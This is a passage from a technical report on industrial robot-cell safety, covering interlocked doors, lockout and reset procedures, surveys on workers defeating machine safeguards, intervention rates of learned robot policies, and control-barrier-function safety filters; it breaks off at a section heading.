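Accident records alone don't show how many injuries interlocks prevent. Suppose that workers enter each of a thousand cells five times a day, 250 days a year, for a total of 1.25 million entries. If one entry in a million ends in an injury despite the interlock, the records will contain about one injury a year. The records would be the same whether the risk without the interlock was one in 1,000, which would mean 1,250 injuries a year, or one in 100,000, which would mean about a dozen. To tell these cases apart, researchers would need to count entries and compare similar cells with and without interlocks, but removing interlocks for such a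 study would be hard to justify.

Sanderson and colleagues noted in 1986 that no data showed how much safer robots had made workers. There is now some evidence. EHS Today's *Industrial Robots Can Reduce Injuries* (2024) reports that an additional 1.34 robots per thousand workers reduced injury rates by 1.2 per hundred full-time workers. This is the overall effect of using robots, which includes taking people away from presses and heavy lifting, so it does not isolate the effect of the fence.

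The accident records are better evidence of where the protection fails than of whether the interlocked door works. They repeatedly describe people clearing faults near a robot that still had power. The evidence for the door comes mainly from the engineering calculations.

Those calculations also suggest that preventing restarts with somebody inside deserves more effort than making the stopping chain more reliable. If workers enter the example cell ten times a day, or 2,500 times a year, and a colleague restarts the robot with somebody inside once in 100,000 entries, the plant should expect 0.025 such restarts a year, or one every 40 years. That is 50 times the stopping chain's rate of about 0.0005 dangerous failures a year. The one-in-100,000 figure is invented, but it would have to be lower than one in five million for such restarts to be rarer than dangerous failures of the stopping chain.

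### Keeping the robot stopped

The simplest protection against such a restart is a reset button separate from the start button. Somebody has to press the reset button to confirm that the cell is empty, and then give the start command. The reset button must be outside the fence, beyond the reach of anyone inside, and in a place with a full view of the cell. Many safety controllers reset only when the person releases the button, so a button that is stuck or taped down does not reset them.

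A clear view of the cell's interior matters most. A colleague at the next workstation could not see the operator in 1984, and the co-worker in 2024 reset the robot without knowing that anyone was inside. If bins or machines block the view, the designer can add a second button at the far end of the cell. The last worker to leave presses it, walks out, closes the door and presses the outer button within a set time, such as ten seconds. This makes somebody walk past the hidden area before each restart, but it does not protect a person who steps in behind that worker before the door closes.

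A warning sound and a delay before the robot first moves give anyone still inside a last chance to leave or stop it. At a walking speed of 1.6 m/s, a person needs about 2.5 seconds to cross 4 m to the door, which must open from the inside. An emergency-stop button inside the cell could be closer. Neither the door nor the button helps someone who is lying under a conveyor or can't hear the warning through ear protection.

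A pressure-sensitive mat or a laser scanner near the floor can block the reset while it detects a person, without relying on anyone to look. After the 1984 death, NIOSH was already sponsoring work on a system that combined a light curtain, a pressure-sensitive mat and an ultrasonic sensor. Covering the entire floor is difficult because a scanner cannot detect a person behind a solid object, and the hidden area widens with distance. A bin 0.6 m wide and 1 m from the scanner hides a strip 1.8 m wide at 3 m. Someone who has climbed onto a conveyor may be above the scanner's beam. The designer therefore has to place several sensors or remove the places where a person could stand undetected.

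Personal keys replace the search for people with a count. Each worker takes a key from a panel by the door before going in, and the robot cannot start until every key is back. In logical terms, the rule for the restart is

door shut AND key 1 returned AND key 2 returned AND … AND reset pressed

A cell with four people inside, as in the 2016 accident, needs at least four keys. One key for the whole group would protect only the person who carried it, since the others might still be inside when that person left. The method fails if somebody follows a colleague through the open door without taking a key, so it works best where the door is locked and entries are rare enough that people will take a key each time.

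Lockout goes further and removes the robot's energy. A worker switches off the robot at its main switch, fastens the switch with a padlock and keeps the only key. Each additional worker adds their own padlock. The workers then release or block any stored energy, such as compressed air in the gripper or a raised arm that could sink if its brakes released, and press the start button to check that nothing moves. A stop from the door switch is weaker because anyone who can close the door and press reset can undo it.

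US prosecutors in the Ajin case said that OSHA requires employers to cut off a machine's energy during servicing, and gave clearing a sensor fault as an example. Layne likewise recommends a complete power shutdown and lockout for non-routine work. Lockout takes minutes, though, while cleaning a sensor may take seconds, so a plant that has to lock out ten times a day has a reason to fix the cause of the jams.

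A plant must also plan how to free a trapped person. In 1984, colleagues tried several times to move the robot off the operator with its teach pendant, but they freed him only after somebody fetched a second pendant from another robot. Hackaday describes a 1981 death in Japan in which colleagues did not know that opening the fence would switch the robot off. On many arms, the spring-operated brakes would keep a person trapped even after the power is cut. Workers therefore need a way to release the brakes by hand, and somebody has to support the arm so that it does not drop.

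### Working beside a powered robot

Some tasks require the robot to be able to move. The worker in 2018 wanted to see whether his repair had worked, which would have been impossible under lockout. He might have been able to watch safely from outside the fence, through a window or on a camera feed. When watching from outside is not enough, such as when a programmer has to line up a gripper with a part to the millimetre, the robot has to run in manual mode.

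A key switch selects a mode in which the robot can move with the cell door open. The worker inside holds a teach pendant with a three-position enabling switch, and the robot can move only while the worker holds the switch in the middle position. It stops if the worker lets go or squeezes harder, because a startled person may do either. To start a motion, the worker must also press a separate button. If several people are inside, each should have an enabling switch so that any of them can stop the robot.

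The second protection is the speed limit of 250 mm/s. Suppose a worker takes 0.7 seconds to notice an unexpected movement and release the switch, and the robot takes another 0.1 seconds to react. At 250 mm/s, the tool moves 0.2 m before it starts to brake. At the example arm's full speed of 2 m/s, it would move 1.6 m, which is more than the arm's reach. The speed limit also cuts the kinetic energy of the arm and its load by a factor of 64, from 80 joules to 1.25.

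Reduced speed gives people time to get away, but it does not limit how hard the motors can push. A slow robot can still kill someone by trapping them against a fixed object. The robot in the 1984 accident had already stalled and was not moving while it pressed on the operator's chest. Sanderson and colleagues wrote that nobody had yet determined by experiment which speed was safe, and they wanted researchers to base the limit on how quickly workers notice and react to unexpected movements.

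The person with the controls can also cause the accident. OSHA's *Accident Report Detail* describes a 1994 accident in which a worker was inside a machine, adjusting it for a different wheel size. He was holding the robot's controls and apparently activated the robot while he bent over the wheel to check the settings. The robot came in to collect the wheel and crushed him against it. The summary omits which mode the robot was in and whether the controls had an enabling switch. A three-position switch and a low speed would probably have given him a better chance of stopping the robot, but the switch would not have prevented the first movement if he was already holding it in the middle position.

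### What a learned policy changes

None of the four accident studies separates learned policies from other controllers, and Layne thought that most of the deaths he found involved traditional industrial robots. The effects of a learned policy therefore have to be inferred from how the policies work and from accidents with older machines.

People will probably misjudge a robot that is standing still. A taught robot may be waiting for a signal, such as a sensor reading that shows a part is in place, and can start when a worker clears the fault. But the plant can list those signals. A learned policy acts on whole camera images, so almost any change in the scene might set the robot moving again, including a worker picking up a part or putting an arm in front of the bin.

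The closest precedent is a 2015 death at a water-bottling company involving a driverless forklift, which Schoonover, Rappin and colleagues (2019) describe in *FACE Investigations Make Recommendations to Improve the Safety of New Types*. The forklift had stopped because its sensors detected an obstruction, probably a piece of plastic stuck to the forks. Investigators believe a worker bent or knelt under the raised forks to remove it, outside the area the sensors covered. Once the plastic was gone, the forklift resumed operation and the forks came down on him. The manufacturer's instructions were to press the emergency stop before removing an obstruction, because the forklift would otherwise restart automatically.

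The forklift had one simple rule for resuming, and the worker either did not know it or forgot it. A learned policy has no such rule that a plant could write on a sign. The safe practice is to treat the arm as moving unless its drives cannot produce torque. A "pause" button in the policy's software only stops new commands from reaching the drives, which can still produce torque. Signal lamps should therefore show the state of the drives, not the state of the policy.

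The robot's next movement is also harder to foresee. The worker in 2018 had watched two complete cycles before he stepped forward, and he still misjudged the third. Two cycles are even weaker evidence about a policy that can take a different path each time. If the arm stays out of some part of the cell in n independent runs, the 95 per cent upper limit on the probability that it enters that part on the next run is

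1 − 0.05^(1/n)

For two runs this is 78 per cent, and for a hundred it is still 3 per cent. The formula also assumes that the scene doesn't change, but a person who walks into it changes it.

Sanderson and colleagues suggested painting the robot's full range of motion on the floor, because the operator in 1984 had not recognised the danger behind the robot. For a learned policy, the line should mark the whole restricted space and not just the places where the arm normally goes.

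Workers will have to enter the cell more often if a learned policy drops parts or leaves them tangled, and each entry is another chance for a mistaken restart. But a policy that recovers from its own failed grasps could require fewer entries than a taught program, which usually stops at the first fault. In the earlier calculation, cutting entries from ten to five a day halves the expected number of mistaken restarts. Plants should therefore count entries as well as picks when they compare two versions of a policy.

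### Demonstrations and corrections

In training by imitation, people show the robot what to do, which may bring them closer to a powered arm than production would. The safest arrangement is to steer the robot from outside the fence, with a joystick or a second, smaller arm that the robot copies. The demonstrator watches through the fence or on a screen, and the door stays shut. In hand-guiding, the demonstrator moves the arm through the task by hand, within reach of every joint. Hand-guiding therefore needs the protections of manual mode, and the policy should be disconnected so that only the person's hand moves the arm.

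Even when the demonstrator stays outside, somebody has to put the parts back after each attempt. If a helper goes in after each of 500 demonstrations, the plant could have 500 entries in a week, a fifth of the number the earlier calculation assumed for a whole year. Each entry requires a stop, a closed door and a reset, and the helper and the demonstrator will soon want to leave the door open. A drawer or turntable that carries the parts through the fence would avoid most entries. Without one, the team can prepare twenty bins at a time and go in once for all of them.

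Corrections are probably more dangerous than demonstrations, because control passes back and forth between a person and the policy. The policy works on its own until it makes a mistake, then a person takes over, completes the task and hands control back. If the person is inside the cell, an error about who is in control can let the policy move the arm while the person is still reaching for a part.

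Nobody should correct a policy from inside the fence while the robot runs at full speed. If the team has to be close, the policy can run with the 250 mm/s limit active and a person holding an enabling switch. The safety controller must enforce the limit, since the policy's commands may far exceed it. At the limit, a 0.4-second batch of actions can move the tool 0.1 m, compared with 0.8 m at top speed. If the demonstrator needs both hands for the controls, a second person can hold the enabling switch on the pendant, or a three-position pedal can replace it.

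The handover should require a deliberate action from the person, and the arm should stay still if they give no command or release the joystick. Some training software resumes the policy automatically when the person stops giving commands. This is convenient when everyone is outside the cell, but with somebody inside it would recreate the forklift accident, because the robot would start moving just when the person believed the work was finished.

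## Guards that people disable

The fourth premise is that the guard stays in use. Factory workers sometimes defeat a safeguard, meaning they make it ineffective so that they can use the machine in a way its designer did not intend. If somebody defeated the example cell's interlock, the arm would keep swinging at 2 m/s when the door opened, however reliable the stopping circuit was.

### How often people do it

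Most of the figures come from Germany's accident insurers. Apfeld, Huelke and colleagues (2006), in *Manipulation von Schutzeinrichtungen an Maschinen*, collected 940 short questionnaires from people who worked in metalworking companies or inspected them. About 65 per cent of the respondents were insurers' inspectors or safety professionals. On average, respondents estimated that people had permanently or temporarily defeated just under 37 per cent of machine safeguards. The companies' own safety professionals gave a lower estimate of just under a third, perhaps because they knew their plants best or because they had the most reason to play the problem down.

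Sources differ on what the 37 per cent refers to. Apfeld and colleagues asked about safeguards, but a DGUV press release about the same study gives 37 per cent as the minimum share of stationary industrial machines affected. The two shares can differ widely because one machine may have several safeguards. If every machine had three safeguards and people defeated 37 per cent of all safeguards at random, 75 per cent of machines would have at least one defeated. If instead 37 per cent of machines had one of their three safeguards defeated and the rest had none, only 12 per cent of safeguards would be defeated.

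The insurers ran a second survey between 2020 and 2022, with 839 respondents. DGUV's *Current figures on the defeating of safeguards* gives the resulting estimate that people defeat safeguards on 27.2 per cent of machines, with 17.2 per cent defeated temporarily for particular tasks and 10 per cent permanently. Of the respondents, 45.4 per cent said that people frequently or permanently defeat movable guards, such as the door of the example cell, compared with 32.1 per cent for fixed guards and 14.9 per cent for protective devices such as light curtains, which get in the way less.

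The two surveys' figures, 37 and 27 per cent, cannot be read as a decline because the first survey counted safeguards in metalworking and the second counted machines in all industries. In wood and metal companies, the closest match to the earlier sample, the newer estimate was 39.6 per cent of machines. Still, most respondents (57.3 per cent) believed the problem had shrunk over the previous decade.

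The second survey recruited respondents at trade fairs and seminars, in trade journals and through social media advertising. Nobody knows how many people ignored the invitation, and those with a bad experience may have been more likely to answer. Suppose that people defeat safeguards on 40 per cent of machines in half of all companies and on 10 per cent in the other half. The true average is 25 per cent, but if people from the first group are twice as likely to respond, the survey gives 30 per cent. A larger sample would not correct this. The survey could also underestimate the problem, because respondents were estimating how often safeguards are defeated and workers have reason to hide this from them.

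The survey's comparisons between the three kinds of safeguard are more trustworthy than the overall level, because the same people judged all three. People can also recall a specific case more easily than they can estimate a percentage. Of the respondents, 50.7 per cent knew of a case in which a superior had been aware of a defeated safeguard. This is evidence that managers often know, though one remembered case doesn't mean that a company generally tolerates the practice.

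*Identifying the human factors associated with the defeating of interlocks*, a much smaller study from HSE, the British workplace-safety regulator, had similar findings for computer-controlled machine tools. Managers, supervisors and operators all felt that defeating interlocks was the norm. According to Procter's *How to design machine guards to deter defeating of interlocks*, HSE warns against generalising from its small sample of small and medium-sized firms. Interlocks can also stay defeated for a long time. *Engineering firm prosecuted for guard interlock failings* reports that a machinist nearly lost a finger while clearing metal chips from a milling machine whose door interlock had been out of action for at least two years.

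None of these studies is specific to robot cells, and some reasons for defeating a guard on a lathe, such as wanting to watch the cut closely, may be weaker for a robot that picks parts out of bins. But defeated guards could be much rarer on robot cells than on other machines and still be a problem. The example cell's stopping chain has about 5 × 10⁻⁴ dangerous failures a year, so if a yearly test finds the faults, the chain is out of order about 0.026 per cent of the time. If people had permanently defeated the door interlock on 1 per cent of such cells, a tenth of the survey's estimate for machines in general, a worker would be nearly 40 times as likely to meet a defeated interlock as a faulty stopping chain.

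### Why people do it

The usual explanation is that people defeat safeguards that slow down or prevent a task they have to do. In the later German survey, 63.3 per cent of respondents named fault clearance as one of the tasks for which people most often defeat safeguards, ahead of setting up (52.1 per cent) and repair (51.1 per cent). Many robot injuries also happen during fault clearance.

Apfeld and colleagues looked at the reasons more closely. Whenever inspectors found a defeated safeguard on a routine visit, or somebody showed them one, they filled in a longer questionnaire, ideally with the machine's operator. This produced 202 cases, mostly machining centres, presses, lathes and milling machines. Of these machines, 58 per cent dated from 1995 or later, so old equipment did not explain the problem. Where people had defeated a safeguard for automatic running or for setting up, about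 30 to 40 per cent of the machines had no safe way to do the job with the safeguard working. In the shorter questionnaire, 43 per cent of the reasons respondents gave concerned time or output.

Apfeld and colleagues explain that operators defeat guards because doing so speeds up the work immediately and is rarely punished. In almost 60 per cent of the cases, the company tolerated it. Accidents are also rare enough on any one machine that operators learn from experience to expect little danger. On a scale from 1 to 6, operators rated the added hazard at 2.5 on average, compared with 4.2 for inspectors.

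Almost a third of the operators considered the safeguard a form of harassment and thought the machine didn't need one. These attitudes could be a cause of the behaviour or a justification after the fact, and the study cannot determine which. But attitudes alone do not explain why people defeat safeguards much more often for some tasks than for others.

Tests in Quebec suggest that the incentive to bypass a guard depends on the task. *Understanding and preventing bypassing of safeguards on machinery through an assessment tool* (Haghighi, 2020) lists 72 possible incentives, from poor visibility to indifferent managers. The user marks which ones apply to a task, and the tool rates the probability that the safeguard will be defeated as low, moderate, significant or high. Five safety practitioners at four companies tried it on 18 machines and 37 activities. *Testing and Improving an ISO 14119-Inspired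 Tool to Prevent Bypassing Safeguards* lists the full results. The same interlocked enclosure around a conveyor scored "high" for clearing jams but "moderate" for weekly cleaning, and the one robot cell scored "high" for teaching the robot. The practitioners' satisfaction with the tool was 82 per cent, but that does not show whether its ratings predict what workers do.

A guard that someone defeats for one task often stays defeated. In more than two-thirds of the German cases where people had defeated a safeguard for a special task, they also left it defeated during automatic running. If the next person to open the door of a robot cell doesn't know the guard is defeated, they will expect the arm to stop. Five per cent of the operators were unaware that their machine had a defeated safeguard.

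### How often a learned policy needs help

Workers are more tempted to disable a guard if a learned policy often gives them a reason to open the door. Developers usually publish success rates, running hours or percentages of autonomy instead of the number of times someone had to go in, so readers need to convert these figures into a number of entries.

The worst figures come from *PhAIL* (Arkhangelskiy, 2026), a public benchmark that tested four publicly available models on an arm that moved spoons, towels, scissors and batteries from one bin to another, much like the robot in the example cell. According to the launch post, the models ran for 2.7 to 4.0 minutes between failures or assists, which means 15 to 22 interruptions an hour. This overstates how often someone would need to enter a cell, because an attempt that only ran out of time counts as a failure. A narrower measure is the safety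 stop, which the supervisor triggered when the robot did something unsafe, such as pushing a bin off the table. This happened in 2.0 to 18.6 per cent of runs. If every run lasted the full four minutes, there was a safety stop every 22 minutes with the worst model and every 3.3 hours with the best. Items dropped out of reach would be a further reason to enter the cell. Arkhangelskiy trained each model with its developer's default recipe, so a plant that tuned one to its own parts should do better.

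Companies report much better results from their own robots. Physical Intelligence's *π∗0.6* (2025) describes a model that made espresso drinks from 5:30 am to 11:30 pm. Training on its own experience and on human corrections had at least halved its failure rate on some tasks, and it succeeded more than 90 per cent of the time. In a later post, Physical Intelligence (2026) reports that an Ultra robot packed real warehouse orders for a full shift at 96.4 per cent autonomy. If the shift lasted eight hours, people were in control for about 17 minutes. That could mean 35 interventions of half a minute or three of nearly six minutes, with very different numbers of entries. Ultra's helpers work remotely, so most of the interventions probably involved no entry.

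How often a robot stops depends on its working speed as well as its success rate. Ars Technica's *From folding boxes to fixing vacuums, GEN-1 robotics model hits 99% reliability* (2026) reports 99 per cent reliability for a model from Generalist. Ultra's robots pack about 165 items an hour, according to RoboHorizon's *Physical Intelligence AI Hits 92% Autonomy in Real-World Robot Trials* (2026). A robot working at that speed with 99 per cent reliability would fail about 1.65 times an hour. At the 600 picks an hour assumed earlier for the example cell, it would fail six times an hour, and limiting it to one failure per eight-hour shift would require a success rate of 99.98 per cent. Based on interviews with roboticists, Rivière and Denain's *Where Autonomy Works* (2026) puts the reliability of the best warehouse picking robots above 99 per cent and possibly at 99.9 per cent.

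Figure's humanoid robots have done some of the longest runs. The company's *F.02 Contributed to the Production of 30,000 Cars at BMW* reports more than 1,250 hours of loading sheet metal and over 90,000 parts. The targets were no interventions in a shift and all three parts placed correctly in more than 99 per cent of cycles, but Figure does not give the rates it achieved. A robot that just met the placement target could have had 300 faulty cycles, or about one every four hours. In May 2026, Figure's newer robots sorted nearly 250,000 packages in 200 hours without a hardware failure, according to Human Progress' *Humanoid robots process 250k packages without failure*. People may still have had to clear jams. If nobody did, the 95 per cent upper limit on the rate of such interventions is 3/200, or 0.015 an hour.

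The table converts these figures to a year of 4,000 hours, on the pessimistic assumption that every stoppage sends someone into the cell.

| Basis | Stoppages per hour | Entries per year |
|---|---|---|
| Failures or assists in PhAIL | 15 to 22 | 60,000 to 89,000 |
| Safety stops only, from Arkhangelskiy | 0.3 to 2.8 | 1,200 to 11,000 |
| 99 per cent success at 165 items an hour | 1.65 | 6,600 |
| Figure's placement target at BMW, just met | 0.24 | 960 |
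| One stoppage per eight-hour shift | 0.125 | 500 |
| 200 hours without any entry | at most 0.015 | at most 60 |

The range is so wide that learned policies have no typical rate, and each plant has to measure its own. The rate can also jump without warning. In PhAIL, putting the camera where one bin blocked its view of the other cut one model's completion rate by 22 percentage points. *Physical AI takes robots into factory pilots and home trials* (Salvador, 2026) reports that Figure's robots completed 56 per cent of household trials in homes they had never seen, compared with 9 per cent for a model trained without Figure's data on human behaviour. Even at 56 per cent, a factory starting on a new product would need people to go through the guard door all day to deal with failures.

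If the policy in the example cell stops twice an hour and each stoppage needs a person inside, workers enter 8,000 times a year, compared with 500 times at one stoppage per shift. If stopping, resetting and restarting add a minute to each visit, the plant loses 133 hours of production a year to the interlock with the worse policy and about eight with the better one. Defeating the interlock would therefore save sixteen times as much time with the worse policy, even though the door, the switch and the workers are the same. At the earlier estimate of one mistaken restart per 100,000 entries, one would happen every 12.5 years with the worse policy and every 200 years with the better one. That estimate assumes a working interlock. If the workers have defeated it, each of the 8,000 visits may bring someone within reach of a moving arm.

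### Fewer reasons to open the door

The most effective remedy is to remove people's reason for going in. A policy can learn to pick up a part it has dropped or put a tangled one aside. Figure's software triggers an automatic reset when the policy gets stuck, according to Particle.news' *Figure AI Says Helix-02 Humanoids Pass 24-Hour Fully Autonomous Run*. The integrator can also add cheap hardware, such as a sloping floor under the bins so that dropped parts slide to a hatch outside the fence. These measures don't weaken the safeguards, because the arm stays inside the restricted space however many times it retries. Ordinary software should still limit the number of attempts, since a robot that keeps pushing at a jam can make it worse.

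Remote helpers clear many of the remaining faults by looking through the robot's cameras and steering the arm, then handing control back. If they solved nine out of ten of the 8,000 stoppages, workers would enter 800 times a year. It helps if the robot requests assistance early, before a part falls where only a person can reach it. *Data centers to factory floors* (Stevens, 2026) describes factory robots from Walden Robotics that keep learning during use and ask for help when they need it.

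Remote assistance makes a door with a disabled interlock more dangerous, because a helper in another building may start the arm without seeing a worker who has just walked in. The helper's commands should pass through the same safety-rated limits as the policy's, and the control for resetting the system after someone enters should stay at the cell.

Some faults will always require a worker to reach into the bin, and entry then has to be quick. According to DGUV, workers have an incentive to defeat a safeguard when the manufacturer provides no adequate safe operating mode for the task. For the example cell, a useful mode would park the arm on request, remove the torque from its drives, release the door and let the policy continue from the same point after the reset. The policy's computer can stay on throughout, which saves 89 hours over 8,000 entries if a reboot would take 40 seconds. A window,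 a camera or manual mode can let a worker watch the gripper move when the task requires it. In the 2006 study, a restricted view of the work was the most strongly rated drawback of safeguards.

### Switches, records and managers

A plant can fit a highly coded switch to the door. *Testing and Improving an ISO 14119-Inspired Tool* also suggests restricting access to keys and tools and fitting alarms that detect a defeated safeguard. These measures are worth having, but they don't remove the reason for defeating the guard. A worker who still loses a minute at every jam may look for another way to bypass it, so a plant that fits a coded switch should also make entry quicker.

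The control system can also check for signs that workers have defeated an interlock. If workers cleared 40 jams inside the cell in a week but the door signal changed only five times, somebody should inspect the door. If the robot's cameras show a person in the cell while the door signal indicates "shut", either the interlock has failed or someone is trapped inside. The software can raise an alarm and request a stop, but engineers should give it no credit in the safety calculation. In the later German survey, 72.4 per cent of respondents favoured "intelligent" safeguards of this general kind, more than any other measure.

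A clear commitment by management came second, with 66.9 per cent. In companies where a superior had known of a defeated safeguard, respondents estimated that people defeated safeguards on 33 per cent of machines, compared with 22.9 per cent elsewhere. DGUV takes this as a sign of management's influence. But some of the gap would exist without that influence, because a superior can only know about defeating in a company where it has happened. The advice is still sensible, because a manager who sets an output target that workers can reach only by skipping the stop is encouraging them to defeat the door, whatever they learned in safety training.

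Outside engineers need the same supervision. In the survey, 21.3 per cent of respondents had seen a manufacturer's staff defeat safeguards, most often during installation and test runs. A learned policy may need weeks of adjustment on site, and each retraining can bring the engineers back. The plant should check the interlock after every visit, before normal production resumes.

DGUV's *Prevent the defeating of safeguards* states that companies must treat a machine with a high incentive for defeating as unsafe and must not operate it. For a robot with a learned policy, a software update can change that incentive. An update that makes the robot pick faster but jam four times as often could make a cell unsafe by this standard, even if the fence and door stay the same. The plant can protect against this by setting a maximum number of entries per shift before it installs the update, and restoring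 the old version if entries exceed that limit.

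## Harm that happens with the door closed

If all five premises hold for the example cell, the robot cannot strike anyone, but it can still break a part, burst a can, start a fire or put the wrong item in a box. Some of this harm reaches people anyway, because smoke and vapour pass through a mesh fence and products leave the factory.

### Five kinds of harm

The most ordinary of these harms is damage to the robot, its tool or whatever it touches. A former safety engineer at Figure alleges in a 2025 lawsuit that one of the company's humanoids malfunctioned and punched a refrigerator. According to Futurism, the suit says the robot left a gash a quarter of an inch (6 mm) deep in the stainless-steel door and narrowly missed an employee. If this is true, a fence would have protected the employee, but preventing the damage to the refrigerator would have required a limit on the robot's speed or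 force.

A robot can also release something that passes through a mesh fence. Youn (2018), in *24 Amazon workers sent to hospital after robot accidentally unleashes bear spray*, quotes an official finding that an automated machine in a New Jersey warehouse punctured a 9-ounce can of bear repellent. Twenty-four workers went to hospital, one of them in critical condition, and medical staff treated 30 more at the scene. The spray affected these 54 people even though the warehouse has ventilation and covers about 1.3 million square feet (WSHU, 2018). Early accounts differ on the cause; Morris (2018), in *Bear Repellent Discharge Sends 2 Dozen Amazon Employees to Hospital*, wrote that the can fell off a shelf.

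If the machine squeezed the can, a limit on gripping force might have kept it intact. If the machine ran over it, the warehouse would have needed to keep aerosols out of the robots' way. A solid enclosure with its own air extraction could have contained the spray in either case.

Fire is a risk wherever robots carry batteries or handle things that burn. In July 2021, three robots collided on the storage grid of an online grocery warehouse in Erith, London, and caused a fire, according to Ocado Group's *Statement regarding incident at Erith Customer Fulfilment Centre* (2021). About 800 staff left the building. London Fire Brigade's *Warehouse fire* (2021) reports that the fire began around midday and that around 100 firefighters brought it under control by 2:17 the next morning.

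A traffic system should have prevented the collision. Ingenia's *Hives of activity* explains that each Ocado robot needs clearance to enter a square of the grid, and that a square becomes free only when the previous robot reports leaving it. This is meant to prevent collisions even if a robot breaks down. When it failed, the sprinklers and other fire measures confined the damage to less than 1 per cent of the grid, and nobody was hurt.

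Chen, Gao and colleagues (2026) tested the mixing of incompatible substances in *HazardArena*. They told a real robot arm to mix cleaning products, using harmless substitutes for anything dangerous. The arm's learned policy had trained only on safe tasks, but it completed the dangerous one in 17 of 100 trials. The surest safeguard is to keep one of the two products out of the cell. If the job needs both, something has to check what an instruction means before the robot carries it out.

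Finally, a robot can turn out a faulty product. In July 2018, welding robots at a Subaru plant in Indiana missed some spot welds around the B-pillar, the post between the front and rear doors, which weakens the car's body in a crash. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 18V-508* (2018), which Subaru submitted to the US road-safety agency, gives improper programming as the cause. The recall covered 293 cars, and Subaru estimated that about 1 per cent, or three cars, had the defect. Only nine of the 293 had been sold, according to Consumer Reports' *2019 Subaru Ascent Recall*.

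A routine sampling inspection found the fault five days after production of the affected cars began. The inspectors may have been lucky. If three of the 293 cars were faulty and they checked 30 at random, they had only a 28 per cent chance of finding a faulty one. Subaru later used the welding robots' operating records to decide which cars to recall. A plant could check such records for every car before it leaves, instead of relying on a sample. Checking every car matters more with a learned policy, whose errors are likely to be scattered in the same way.

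Sprinklers, air extraction, separate storage and final inspection work even if the policy sends the worst possible commands, but most of them act only after something has gone wrong. To prevent a burst can or a collision, the plant has to limit what the robot does inside its restricted space.

### Limits on speed, force and torque

The simplest limits cap a single quantity. A speed cap reduces the energy of every impact, a force cap limits how hard the gripper can squeeze, and a torque cap limits how hard the arm can push.

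Under the control rule described earlier, a joint's torque grows with the gap between the requested and measured angles. Suppose the policy sets a target 0.5 radians beyond a solid wall. With a stiffness of 500 newton-metres per radian, the base joint of the example arm produces 250 newton-metres, and the tool, 1.3 m away, pushes on the wall with 192 newtons. A torque cap of 65 newton-metres reduces the push to 50 newtons. But the same torque produces twice the force at half the distance from the joint, so the designer has to set the cap for the point closest to the joint where the arm could press on something fragile.

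One fixed cap on grip force rarely suits every object. Each finger of the example gripper needs 247 newtons to hold a 10 kg part while the arm brakes, and that might crush a thin can. A cap low enough for the can would let the heavy part slip. The system therefore has to recognise the object to set the right limit, and if it misidentifies the object, it will set the wrong one.

### Slowing down near a boundary

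A speed cap has a similar weakness. The arm can safely move at 2 m/s in open space but not when it is about to enter a bin. A safety filter can adjust the limit continuously, and many filters do this with a control barrier function.

Let h be the distance from the tool to something it must not touch, such as the side of a bin. While the tool approaches, h shrinks, so its rate of change dh/dt is negative. The filter requires

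dh/dt ≥ −a × h

where a is a positive number that the designer chooses. In other words, the approach speed may not exceed a times the remaining distance. With a = 2 per second, the tool may approach at 0.8 m/s when it is 0.4 m away and at 0.2 m/s when it is 0.1 m away. At the boundary itself, it may not approach at all.

To see why the tool never crosses the boundary, multiply h by e^(at) and take the rate of change:

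d/dt (h × e^(at)) = e^(at) × (dh/dt + a × h) ≥ 0

The bracket cannot be negative, because that is exactly what the filter requires. The product h × e^(at) therefore never decreases, which gives

h(t) ≥ h(0) × e^(−at)

A tool that starts 0.4 m away is still at least 54 mm away after one second and at least 7 mm away after two. The distance can keep shrinking, but it does not reach zero.

Among the commands that satisfy the condition, the filter usually chooses the one closest to the policy's request. If the tool is 0.4 m from the side of the bin and the policy requests 1.5 m/s towards that side and 0.6 m/s along it, the filter cuts the speed towards the side to 0.8 m/s and leaves the speed along it unchanged. If the policy requests a slow approach, the filter changes nothing.

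### When the guarantee fails

The proof is correct, but it applies to the value of h that the computer calculates. The real arm will stay clear only if the sensors measure the distance correctly, the model predicts how the arm responds to a command, and the motors can brake hard enough.

If a camera places the side of the bin 50 mm too far away, the filter still allows 0.1 m/s when the tool touches it. That is a gentle knock for a steel bin, but it could break glass. An object that the camera misses has no h, so the arm can hit it at full speed.

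In the usual model, the filter corrects the motion continuously. If it instead checked only the start of each 0.4-second batch of actions, then with a = 3 per second it would allow 1.2 m/s at a distance of 0.4 m. The tool would travel 0.48 m before the next check, which is more than that distance. The filter therefore has to check every step of the batch, including those the policy planned several images ago.

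Braking limits how large *a* can be. A tool that follows the permitted speed exactly has to decelerate at *a* times its current speed. With *a* = 2 per second and a speed of 2 m/s, that is 4 m/s², which is within the example arm's braking rate of 5 m/s². With *a* = 8 per second, the filter would let the arm continue at 2 m/s until it was 0.25 m from the boundary. The arm needs 0.4 m to stop, so it would overrun the boundary by 0.15 m even with perfect sensors.

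Sometimes no command satisfies the condition, for example when an object on a conveyor moves towards the arm faster than the arm can retreat. The designer has to decide in advance what the filter should do in that case. *FAITH*, a learned filter from 2026, approaches the command with the lowest predicted peak harm. In a demonstration, a humanoid robot recovered from a light push without touching the boxes around it. But *FAITH* offers no formal guarantee, and its hardware tests produced no safety statistics.

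### A filter built around ISO 10218

Parma, Tonola and colleagues (2026), in *Embedding ISO 10218 Safety Compliance in Robots via Control Barrier Functions*, addressed the braking problem by changing h. Their robot works near people, so the boundary moves. They set h to the smallest distance there would be between the person and the robot if it braked now, minus a margin of 0.25 m, instead of using the current distance. The prediction accounts for the person's measured speed and acceleration.

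They compared two versions of this filter with a standard method, which slows the robot on the assumption that the person keeps approaching at a constant speed. In simulation, each controller ran the same pick-and-place task with the same recorded human movements for 15,000 seconds, a little over four hours.

| Controller | Laps completed | Seconds per lap | Path points reached |
|---|---|---|---|
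| Standard method | 41 | 366 | 100% |
| Barrier filter alone | 994 | 15 | 62.9% |
| Barrier filter that also limits detours | 789 | 19 | 92.9% |

With the standard method, the robot spent so much time stopped or nearly stopped that the method would be useless in most factories. The robot was fastest with the filter alone, but it swerved off its path and into the operator's workspace. Limiting these detours reduced the number of laps by about a fifth and made the robot much more predictable.

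In a test on a real arm, h sometimes became negative while the robot was still moving towards the person, because the person had approached quickly and the arm could not reverse at once. Parma and colleagues suggest a larger margin for such cases. They conclude that their framework mathematically guarantees safety, but their test shows that the guarantee depends on how people move and how hard the arm can brake.

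The computer also failed to find an answer within 2 milliseconds in 0.0004 per cent of control cycles, or about seven times an hour at 500 cycles a second. Each time, it repeated its previous command. One repeated command lasting 2 milliseconds is probably harmless, but the filter ran in Python on a desktop processor and would need a great deal of work before anyone could assign it a performance level.

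### Filters on learned policies

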